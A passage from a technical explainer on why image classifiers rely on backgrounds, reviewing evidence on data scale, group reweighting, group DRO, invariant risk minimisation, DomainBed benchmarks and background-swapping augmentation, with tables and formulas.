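A larger network could still switch earlier if it learned the object from fewer images, or later if its main advantage was in learning the background. Marty and colleagues used only one network size, so their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. That would require separate learning curves for the object and the background at several network sizes.

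## What more data and more varied data change

The description-length account predicts that a network moves from the background to the object as its training set grows, assuming that the new images come from the same source as the old ones. But "more data" can mean several different things, and they don't all have the same effect on the link between background and label:

- More images with the same correlation. Doubling every group in Waterbirds would give 9,590 images, including 112 waterbirds on land. The background rule would still be right on 95% of them.
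- More backgrounds per class. Waterbirds might appear on rivers and mudflats as well as lakes. A background rule then has to cover more scenes, so it takes more bits to state, but it becomes less accurate only if landbirds appear in some of the same places.
- More minority-group images. Adding 1,000 images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water would lower the background rule's accuracy from 95% to 79%.
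- Finer class labels. If the task is to tell gulls from pelicans, the sea behind both of them is little help.

### More images from the same source, and finer labels

Xiao and colleagues tested dataset size and label detail separately to find out why networks trained on all of ImageNet had smaller BG-gaps than networks trained on its nine broad classes. They built a new training set with 16 narrow ImageNet classes in each broad class, 144 in total, and about four times as many images as ImageNet-9.

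They trained networks on subsets of this collection, ranging from about 11,000 images (a quarter of the size of ImageNet-9) to the full set of about 180,000. Accuracy rose on every test set as the number of images grew, but the BG-gap stayed almost the same.

One experiment varied the labels but kept the images fixed, merging the narrow classes in steps to give 144, 72, 36, 18 or 9 labels. The BG-gap was 13.3 points with the finest labels, 2.3 points smaller than with the coarsest. Networks trained on finer labels also did better on Mixed-Next, where every background comes from the next class in the list, but slightly worse on unaltered photographs.

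Neither change comes close to explaining the 6.0-point gap of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, and Xiao and colleagues did not determine what does. They suggested that reducing the gap might take more images of these classes than ImageNet contains, or that images from other classes might be responsible. The nine broad classes cover only 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes. Perhaps the other 630 show familiar backgrounds behind unrelated objects, so that the model no longer associates grass, for instance, with animals. That would be a change in variety more than in size, but the study did not test this.

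The finding that size makes no difference is also less secure than it looks. The same paper gives full results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9 and another trained on IN-9L, which is about four times as large:

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet-9 | Trained on IN-9L |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 73.8% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 53.6% | 75.6% |
| BG-gap | 20.2 points | 14.3 points |
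| Object on black | 63.2% | 84.1% |
| Background only (Only-BG-T) | 40.5% | 43.6% |

Here the gap shrank by about 6 points. Any of several differences between the two comparisons might account for the disagreement. The size experiment used a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times smaller than usual, because training on the small subsets didn't converge otherwise. The mix of narrow classes also differed, and ImageNet-9 contains only photographs with bounding boxes, while IN-9L has no such restriction.

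The last two rows of the table are more informative than the BG-gap. With four times as many images, accuracy rose by 21 points on objects without scenery but by only 3 on scenery without objects. The network seems to have learned mostly about objects from the extra images. Accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose by 22 points, so more data can help with unusual backgrounds even if the BG-gap stays constant.

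### More variety with the same number of images

To separate the effects of variety and quantity, an experiment has to add variety without adding images. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) did this for convolutional networks (CNNs) in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, using viewpoints instead of backgrounds. One dataset, iLab, contains photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, seen from six directions. Another, Biased-Cars, contains computer-generated street scenes with five car models and five ranges of viewing angle. They also used handwritten digits that varied in position or size.

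The design for each dataset was as follows:

1. Draw a grid with one row per object category and one column per viewpoint.
2. Set aside one cell in every row and every column for testing. No network sees these combinations in training.
3. Choose some of the remaining cells for training, with equal numbers in every row and column.
4. Fill the training set with a fixed number of images from the chosen cells: 3,400 for the cars, 70,000 for the toys and 54,000 for the digits.
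5. Repeat with more cells and fewer images from each.

When training uses 18 of iLab's 36 combinations of category and viewpoint, each supplies about 3,900 images, compared with the roughly 2,300 each would supply if training used 30. The networks were trained from scratch to predict both the category and the viewpoint.

As the number of training combinations grew, accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially in all the datasets. Accuracy on new images of the training combinations fell somewhat, because each category became more varied while the number of images stayed the same. A model trained on the less varied set would therefore have scored higher on an ordinary test.

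These curves show the geometric mean of the category and viewpoint accuracies. Category accuracy alone didn't always rise steadily, which the researchers attribute to the random choice of combinations. They also checked whether larger training sets did better only because those sets contained viewpoints closer to the held-out ones. When they added the closest viewpoints first and more distant ones later, accuracy on the held-out combinations still rose.

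Adding combinations also weakens the correlation between viewpoint and category. With 18 combinations in iLab, each viewpoint appears with three categories, so a rule based on viewpoint alone is right a third of the time. With 30, it is right a fifth of the time, close to the one in six expected from guessing. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of greater diversity from the effect of this weaker correlation.

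Madan and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in the networks' last convolutional layer. For each unit that responded more to category than to viewpoint, they calculated

$$S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}), \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S\,I}$$

Here $\hat a$ is the unit's average activity for its preferred category, and $\bar a$ is its average for the others. $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its highest and lowest average activity across viewpoints of the preferred category. A unit gets a high $\Gamma$ if it responds mainly to one category, such as buses, and equally from every viewpoint. The typical $\Gamma$ rose with the number of combinations, as did accuracy on the held-out ones. This correlation doesn't prove that such units cause the improvement.

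The network's design also mattered. Two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, did far better on held-out combinations than one network with shared layers, even when the pair had an eighth as many units.

These results probably carry over to backgrounds to some extent, but that is an inference. Turning a car changes which parts of it are visible, while changing the scenery alters only the area around the car, which a network can learn to ignore.

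Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied quantity and combinations in a similar grid. Their datasets included coloured digits, simple rendered shapes and PUG, a collection of rendered animals in different virtual worlds. For the test of quantity, each object feature had three values and each value appeared in only one combination, as when every digit has its own colour. Four times as many images hardly helped. Accuracy was still 60–80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. (PUG had too few images for this test.)

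That result is what one would expect, because the two features were perfectly correlated, so more images of the same kind could not show which one a label referred to. The test with more combinations is therefore more interesting:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a probe | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance |
| 25–75% | 100% | 60–80% |
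| Above 75% | 100% | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle row, the network represents both features well enough for a probe to read them, but its own predictions are often wrong on new combinations. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that had learned the bird's features but still relied on the background. The accuracies are somewhat inflated because Uselis and colleagues used the test images to choose which version of each network to keep. Training sets with more combinations may also have contained more images, but the test of quantity suggests that extra images alone would have made little difference.

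Above 75%, the networks' internal features came close to a simple sum, with one part for each feature:

$$u_{\text{object},\,\text{background}} \approx u_{\text{object}} + u_{\text{background}}$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that if this holds exactly, and the parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier that gets every unseen combination right. The theorem assumes features with this structure, and networks trained from scratch developed it only after seeing most of the combinations, so the result does not show that two backgrounds per class are enough.

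ImageNet-9 tested both approaches with real scenery. Training on Mixed-Rand, which removes the correlation between background and object class, almost eliminated the BG-gap with no more images than the original training set. Training on four times as many ordinary photographs only reduced the gap, but the resulting network was about 4 points more accurate on Mixed-Rand test images. The extra photographs made it better at recognising objects, even though the background's class still affected its predictions more.

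Extra images from the same camera-trap locations also did little to improve accuracy at new locations. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) studies robots that learn to steer from recorded journeys. With the total amount of data fixed, the robots performed better in unfamiliar places when trained on recordings from more locations than on longer recordings from fewer locations. This evidence is only loosely relevant because steering is a different task from naming animals.

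### More images that contradict the correlation

People collecting training images who know which background is misleading can look for exceptions to the usual pairing of object and background. The first few exceptions seem to help most. In the Waterbirds tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, raising the share of exceptions from 0% to 5% improved worst-group accuracy about twice as much as raising it from 5% to 50%.

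Roder and Schweighofer saw something similar in the one-to-one tasks of Spawrious. When a tenth of the images had a background that all the breeds shared, all the training methods they compared did about equally well. They attribute this to the shared background partly breaking the correlation. The images that weakened the correlation did not need to show every breed on every background.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, varied the majority share in a simulation with 3,000 training examples. Each example had 100 numbers carrying a noisy core feature and 100 carrying a much clearer spurious one. A larger majority share raised the error rate on the worst group for both small and large models, even though the training procedure gave every group equal total weight. Giving the few minority examples more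 weight can't supply the information that additional ones would contain.

### Making a few minority images count for more

When researchers cannot get more minority images, they can change how training uses the ones they have. Three common methods do this, and all require each training image to be labelled with its group.

Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the training set:

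$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

where $\hat p_{g_i}$ is the share of the group that contains image $i$. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. All four groups have the same total weight, so a rule based only on the background is right on half of the weighted images, no better than guessing. In practice, researchers often get this effect by drawing training images from each group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues, in their earlier work on group DRO, reached 88.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds this way, compared with 63.7% for ERM.

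Subsampling throws images away until every group is as small as the smallest. If $S$ is the set of images that remain, the objective is the ordinary average loss over that set:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

For Waterbirds, the balanced subset $S$ has 56 images from each group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, obtained a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% from these images. They question the advice to "just collect more data" when the aim is to improve worst-group accuracy. But their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and a network probably could not learn to recognise birds from 224 images without that pretraining.

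Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\,\max_{g}\,\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and changes the weights gradually:

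1. Start with a weight for each group.
2. Take an image from some group $g$ and calculate its loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change, so that a high loss raises the group's weight.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on this image, by an amount proportional to $q_g$, and repeat.

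Reweighting fixes each group's influence according to its size, while group DRO changes it according to how hard the group turns out to be.

Changing the objective has less effect on a network that can fit every training label. Once the loss is close to zero on every group, so are the average and the maximum, and minimising either one no longer separates one solution from another. With the usual settings, group DRO got 76.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. A much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented a perfect fit, raised that to 84.6%. With the same penalty, ERM fell to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit everything gets the lowest average loss by misclassifying the rare groups.

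Overfitting is also worse for small groups. In the penalised group DRO network, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is tuned, so that training gives small groups more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

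With a wider search over settings, group DRO had the best result in that paper. The comparison by Idrissi and colleagues came out differently:

| Method | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 85.5% |
| Reweighting groups | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| Subsampling groups | – | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 87.1% |

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The three methods in their column that use groups differ by no more than the variation between runs. The columns differ most on ERM, probably because the later team searched more widely for good settings. Much of the advantage the earlier paper found for special objectives therefore seems to depend on how well the researchers tuned the baseline.

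Balancing the two kinds of bird without regard to background did not have the same effect. Subsampling landbirds to match the number of waterbirds gave 82.4%, slightly worse than ERM. This is unsurprising, because subsampling would keep about 56 of the 184 images of landbirds on water and leave the background as reliable a cue as before.

Group labels mattered most for choosing among trained networks. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy on the tuning set instead of worst-group accuracy, accuracy on the worst group fell by an average of 10.4 points for subsampling, 14.9 for group DRO and 17.2 for reweighting across Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. Someone with little time to label backgrounds should therefore start with the tuning set.

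### The flat BG-gap and the description-length prediction

In the size experiment by Xiao and colleagues, the BG-gap did not shrink as the training set grew, as one might expect if more data favour the object. Whether this contradicts the theory depends on the training-set size at which the classifier should switch from background to object. The argument that follows is an inference, because nobody has measured the lengths of the rules for ImageNet-9.

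Backgrounds predict the right class about 40–50% of the time in ImageNet-9, compared with 95% in Waterbirds. As in the invented example, the weaker correlation makes the switch happen earlier. A background rule with 45% accuracy needs about 2.6 bits per label if its errors are spread evenly over the other eight classes, only slightly fewer than the 3.2 bits for guessing. An object rule with 84% accuracy, which a network reached on cut-out objects, would need about 1.1. With 11,000 images, the object rule would then give the shorter description unless it took about 17,000 more bits to state than the background rule.

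That is not an absurd length for a rule about real photographs, so the switch could fall near the bottom of the range that Xiao and colleagues tested. It has almost certainly happened by the size of ImageNet-9, about 45,000 images. A network trained on that many images names the object correctly in 49% of Mixed-Next pictures, where a network that followed the background would nearly always be wrong. The experiment may therefore have mostly covered training sets large enough that the object was already the main clue, and a theory about when the switch happens doesn't require the gap to change much after that.

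A gap can remain after the switch because a classifier can use both the animal and the scenery. The scenery still helps to identify an animal that is small or half hidden, and this will remain true in additional photographs from the same source. The BG-gap is also an awkward measure of a trend, because a network that has learned nothing has a gap of zero. The gap therefore has to grow before it can shrink, and it could look flat in between.

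These results only partly support the theory, though. As a network gets better at recognising objects, it should rely less on the scenery, and the gap should fall at least gradually. The gap does fall in the comparison between ImageNet-9 and IN-9L, but not in the size experiment. The network trained on cut-out objects also scored 84.2% on them, close to the 86.0% that another network reached on whole photographs. Unless the black surroundings made the cut-outs unusually easy, the scenery adds little information beyond the object, and a gap of 20 points shows more reliance on scenery than an efficient learner should need. This fits a pure trade-off between bits less well than it fits the excess reliance on easily available features that Hermann and colleagues measured.

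A more decisive experiment would use photographs whose backgrounds predict the correct label about 95% of the time, starting with a few hundred images. It would measure separate learning curves for objects and backgrounds, as Marty and colleagues did for digits and colours.

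## What theory can guarantee from several training environments

More photographs can help a classifier separate the object from the background only if some of them depart from the usual pairing of background and label. Theory defines this limit exactly, and also shows what a learner can gain from knowing the source of each photograph and how many sources it might need.

### When background and label always agree

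Suppose every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. A rule based on the bird's shape and a rule based on the background then give these answers:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Both rules: "landbird" | No training images. Shape: "landbird". Background: "waterbird" |
| Waterbird | No training images. Shape: "waterbird". Background: "landbird" | Both rules: "waterbird" |

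The two rules give different answers only in the two empty cells, so more images of this kind can't distinguish them. The labels would be the same if the annotators had been naming the scenery, so no method that has only these images and labels can work out whether they meant the object or the scenery.

A trained network still predicts some label for a waterbird on land, and that label depends on the learner's inductive biases, such as simplicity bias, or on knowledge that someone adds. For example, pasting the birds onto other backgrounds and keeping their labels adds the knowledge that the background doesn't matter. Sorting the images by source adds no useful information if background and label agree perfectly in every source.

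### What a second environment adds

The background remains a useful clue if some birds are half hidden or some labels are wrong, even when the training set includes birds on unusual backgrounds. Photographs from a single source aren't enough to tell whether the background will be as reliable a clue elsewhere.

Suppose that shape gives the right label for 75% of the birds at both a seaport and a reservoir, while the background gives it for 90% at the seaport and 80% at the reservoir. The background is the better clue in both places, but only shape is equally reliable in both. This makes shape a candidate for the object rule but doesn't confirm it, because a spurious feature could also happen to be equally reliable in both places.

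Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). They split the network into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an image into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns features into an answer:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The constraint requires a single classifier to be the best in every environment, given the features. If the features include the background, the best weight for the background differs between the seaport and the reservoir, so no single classifier is best in both.

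Checking the constraint exactly would mean fitting a new classifier for every environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\rVert^2\right]$$

Now $\Phi$ produces the score, and $w$ is a number that multiplies it. The gradient measures whether scaling all the scores slightly up or down would lower the loss in environment $e$. The setting $\lambda$ controls the weight of this penalty.

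The bird example shows how the penalty works. Write label, shape and background as +1 or −1, and let the loss be half the squared difference between score and label. If the score is $c$ times the background, the gradient is

$$c^2 - c\,m$$

where $m$ is the average product of background and label, 0.8 at the seaport and 0.6 at the reservoir. The gradient is zero at the seaport when $c=0.8$ and at the reservoir when $c=0.6$, so no value other than zero works for both. For shape, $m$ is 0.5 in both places, and $c=0.5$ brings both gradients to zero.

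### The coloured-digit test

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on handwritten digits, with 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier using only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

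| | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The ERM network relied mostly on colour. IRMv1 came within about six percentage points of the accuracy of a network given images without colour, even though colour was not labelled as the misleading feature in IRMv1's training data.

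The comparison favoured IRMv1, however. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that IRMv1's settings were chosen for the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, while ERM's were arbitrary. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the search covered 50 random trials and ended with a penalty weight of about 91,000. Someone training a classifier for an unfamiliar place has no test images to choose settings with. When Kamath and colleagues drew settings at random, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM. But the network with the best training objective did worse in the test environment than a constant score of zero.

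### Where the practical penalty goes wrong

Kamath and colleagues also found a simple case in which IRMv1 makes matters worse. They reduced each image to two values, shape and colour, and made shape the stronger clue. It was right 90% of the time, while colour was right 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. These are the squared-error losses with unlimited data:

| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Colour right only 10% of the time |
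|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with the strictest penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three predictors choose the same class for every image, but colour changes IRMv1's confidence more than ERM's. IRMv1's penalty measures only the overall scale of the scores, so scores that are too high for some images can cancel scores too low for others. Exact IRM requires each score to correspond to the same average label in every environment. Adding training environments doesn't solve the problem if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in all of them. The failure was milder in neural networks trained on coloured digits, where IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

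Exact invariance is also fragile when data are limited. With three environments, Kamath and colleagues changed the reliability of shape from 75% in each to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, roughly the kind of difference that random sampling produces. Under the strictest version of the penalty, the classifier then gave every image a score of zero.

The same paper has a more encouraging result for exact IRM. In the two-value problem, any two different environments are enough to identify every invariant rule. The paper extends this result to other problems with finitely many possible inputs, provided that the probabilities vary analytically from one environment to another. This means they vary so regularly that their behaviour over a small range determines the rest. If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough.

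### How many environments the linear case needs

Real backgrounds have many properties that can vary. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how the number of environments must grow with the number of spurious dimensions. Their model assumes that:

- there are two classes, equally common in every environment relative to each other as in any other environment;
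- the core features follow a normal distribution around a mean that depends on the class and is the same everywhere;
- the spurious features also follow a normal distribution, but its mean and spread depend on the environment;
- each image is a function of these features, and one could in principle recover them from it;
- the learner knows each image's environment and has unlimited images from each.

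Let $E$ be the number of training environments and $d_s$ the number of spurious dimensions. In the linear case, the image is a linear function of the features, and the representation is also linear. If $E > d_s$, then apart from degenerate coincidences, any useful predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the spurious features, and the best object-based predictor has the lowest loss among them. If $E \le d_s$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best object-based one, so IRM selects the wrong predictor even with unlimited data.

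An invented example with two spurious features shows why. The table gives each feature's average value for waterbirds. Landbirds have the opposite averages, and the amount of random variation is the same everywhere.

| Environment | Water | Open sky | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaport | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reservoir | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Marsh | 2 | −1 | 1 |

With only the seaport and the reservoir, each feature's average varies but the average of their sum does not, so a classifier can satisfy the constraint by using the sum. Adding the marsh rules out that sum, and no other weighted sum of the two features has the same non-zero average in all three places. Each environment adds one equation that the weights must satisfy, and each spurious dimension adds one adjustable weight.

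An earlier theorem from Arjovsky and colleagues requires about $d - r + d/r$ environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent features the representation keeps. With 100 inputs and 10 features, that is 100 environments. They called the theorem pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. The bound from Rosenfeld and colleagues depends only on the number of spurious dimensions, which may be far smaller than the number of pixels.

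### Why the non-linear case can fail

Neural networks are not linear, and for them Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a negative result by constructing a predictor that passes IRM's test without being invariant:

1. Draw a ball around the mean of the spurious features for each class in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of its images.
2. For images inside a ball, pass only the core features to the classifier.
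3. For all other images, pass both the core and the spurious features.
4. Use the classifier that ERM would choose for the full set of features.

This predictor matches the best object-based one on nearly all the training images, so its penalty is tiny. If there are 100 spurious dimensions and each ball's radius is 1.4 times an image's typical distance from the centre, at most about four training images in a million fall outside the balls. In a sufficiently different environment, almost every image falls outside them, and the predictor behaves like ordinary ERM. If the spurious correlation is also strongly reversed there, it misclassifies nearly all the images.

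The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Gradient descent seems unlikely to produce a function that changes its behaviour just outside the training data, particularly if networks tend to learn simple rules. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction also relies on environments that barely overlap. Still, the theorem means that a low IRM penalty alone cannot guarantee good performance in a new environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the training environments must approximately cover the range of possible ones, in which case they would expect ERM to do just as well.

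### The DomainBed comparison

In practice, ERM has been hard to beat even where the theory leaves room for improvement. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared it with eight specialised methods, including IRM, which both researchers had helped to develop. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven datasets. Two use modified digits, one uses the Terra Incognita camera traps, and others vary the style of the picture, such as PACS, which has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.

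For each dataset, the researchers held out each environment in turn for testing and trained on the others. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. For the datasets other than digits, they started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and varied the training images with random crops, flips and colour changes.

The table shows five of the nine methods. CORAL and MMD are meant to make the distribution of features similar across environments. "Test-chosen" means the researchers selected settings using images from the test environment. For the other columns, they selected settings using held-out images from the training environments.

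| Method | Terra Incognita | Coloured digits | All seven datasets | Coloured digits, test-chosen | All seven, test-chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.2% | 52.0% | 67.0% | 58.5% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 47.9% | 51.8% | 66.0% | 70.2% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 47.0% | 52.0% | 65.5% | 61.2% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 46.4% | 51.7% | 67.2% | 57.6% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 49.3% | 51.8% | 66.8% | 63.4% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. IRM had a clear advantage on coloured digits when they used the test environment to choose the settings, but no advantage otherwise. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it comes with a way to choose its settings.

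The coloured-digit figures are averages over three held-out environments, and colour is reversed in only one of them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that baseline methods are accurate in the two environments with the usual correlation and poor in the reversed one. An average of 52% therefore doesn't mean that a network was guessing in all three.

### Replies to DomainBed

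*ERM++* (2023) reports that a more carefully tuned version of ERM outperformed both earlier ERM baselines and recent specialised methods on DomainBed. However, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists higher PACS accuracies for the newer specialised methods Fishr (85.5%) and SAGM (86.4%) than for ERM (83.8%) and IRM (81.1%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reached 85.7% with ERM on the same dataset, so the choice of ERM implementation matters about as much as the choice of method.

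Other replies question the test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the problem's formal definition doesn't address pretrained weights, and warns about leaking information from the test environment. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) object that overall accuracy doesn't show why a method fails, and propose splitting the error into components.

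*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen and three colleagues, 2025) raises the objection most relevant to backgrounds. If a spurious correlation were harmful in the test environment, networks that exploited it would gain accuracy on familiar images and lose it on new ones. On many popular benchmarks, however, the two accuracies rise together. The paper attributes this to test environments that lack harmful changes in spurious correlations. In that case, ERM's good results are weak evidence of how well it handles misleading backgrounds.

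Averaging can also hide the harm. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a search method called OODSelect to find subsets of widely used benchmarks on which the two accuracies no longer rise together. The images within these subsets had recognisable content in common, which matters because such a search might turn up some odd collection of images in any dataset.

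Recent theory draws a similar distinction between types of dataset. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives conditions under which removing a spurious correlation is tractable. Waterbirds and coloured digits roughly meet one of the main ones, because their spurious signals have few dimensions and change strongly. The subtler, higher-dimensional changes in DomainBed-style data can weaken several of them. The paper also varied the amount of data in a version of the coloured digits:

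| Training images | ERM | IRM | Network without colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

Going from 500 to 2,000 images raised ERM's accuracy in the new environment by 21 points, while switching to IRM raised it by at most 3. Shape is much more reliable here than in the original test, since the network without colour reached 93%. When the core feature is reliable, more data can provide much of the improvement that the invariance penalty is meant to provide.

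### Which guarantees could apply to natural photographs

The limit in the two-by-two table applies to photographs without further assumptions. The linear bound is harder to apply to them. DomainBed's version of Terra Incognita has four camera locations, three for training, which would cover at most two spurious dimensions. Vegetation, lighting, ground colour and camera angle already make more than two. Pixels are also not a linear function of such properties, though the features of a pretrained network might come close. One could then apply the bound to the last layer alone, but would first have to count the spurious dimensions in those features.

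The case for IRM is also weaker for photographs than for the coloured digits. People label a photograph by looking at it, so the same image should get the same label wherever it was taken. Arjovsky and colleagues make this point in the dialogue that ends their paper, and suggest that ERM has a good chance of success on such problems, given data from many environments. The spurious correlation in these problems comes mainly from which photographs people collect. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) presents a similar version of the coloured digits, in which the selection of images ties colour to the label but the relation between image and label stays fixed.

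On data like these, a large network can fit every training label. Its loss is then close to zero in every environment, and rescaling its scores can barely lower that loss. The IRMv1 penalty is therefore also close to zero, whether the network relies on the bird, the background or memorised exceptions. The penalty can influence training only while the network still makes errors or gives low-confidence answers. This follows from the formula, and group DRO has a similar difficulty with networks that fit the training set perfectly.

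Photographers and biologists can do more about coverage than about the other conditions. If the training environments span the backgrounds that the classifier will be used on, and each kind of animal appears on enough of them, neither IRM nor ERM has to extrapolate far. None of these theorems gives the number of camera locations needed for such coverage in the desert Southwest, and none applies to a waterbird on airport tarmac if no training photograph shows anything like it.

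## Augmentation that swaps or removes backgrounds

If no training photograph shows a waterbird on land, a program can make one by cutting a waterbird out of another photograph and pasting it onto a picture of a forest. Background swapping does this across a whole training set and keeps each object's label. This adds information that the original images and labels lack, namely that the background doesn't matter.

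### Why the new backgrounds have to be random

Let $y$ be the label and $b$ the background. If a program chooses backgrounds without regard to the label, then

$$P(y,b)=P(y)\,Q(b),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(y\mid b)=P(y)$$

where $Q(b)$ is how often the program uses each background. In the original Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with water and 1.6% of those with land show a waterbird. After random pasting, both figures would be about 23%, the share of waterbirds in the whole set, so knowing the background would no longer help to predict the label. In the earlier example of a classifier with two weights, equal numbers of matching and conflicting backgrounds would reduce the initial push on the background's weight from 1.35 to zero.

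Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9 and tested it on the others. Their results show how much the choice of new background matters:

| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% |
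| Objects on black | 54.6% | 47.6% | 35.9% | 33.0% |

Training on Mixed-Rand instead of the original photographs raised accuracy on Mixed-Next by 22.3 points. The gain on Mixed-Rand was 17.3 points according to the paper's text and 18.0 according to its full results. Training on Mixed-Same brought no such gain, so the improvement came from the random choice of backgrounds rather than from training on pasted objects.

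A network trained on Mixed-Next can learn, for example, to associate fish backgrounds with the class that precedes fish in the list. That rule works only on Mixed-Next, which explains the uneven scores in that row.

Replacing the scenery with black during training also failed. The network did well on objects against black but scored only 35.9% on Mixed-Rand, because training without scenery had not taught it to ignore scenery. Removing backgrounds therefore works only if a program removes them from the test images too.

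Mixed-Rand training lowered accuracy on the original photographs by 12.7 points, from 86.0% to 73.2%. Mixed-Same training, which used backgrounds from the right class, lowered it by 10.9 points. Most of the loss thus seems to come from cutting objects out and separating them from their original scenes, and only about 2 points from making the class of the background random. The researchers had checked only the test cut-outs by hand, so better masks in training might recover some of the loss.

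### Why flips, colour changes and blended images need not help

Augmentation usually means making small random changes to training images, and most of these changes leave the link between object and background intact. A mirrored photograph of a duck on a lake still shows a duck on a lake. Changing the colours can make a classifier rely less on blue water, but the classifier can still use the ripples. A random crop may even cut off most of the duck and leave a picture of water labelled "waterbird".

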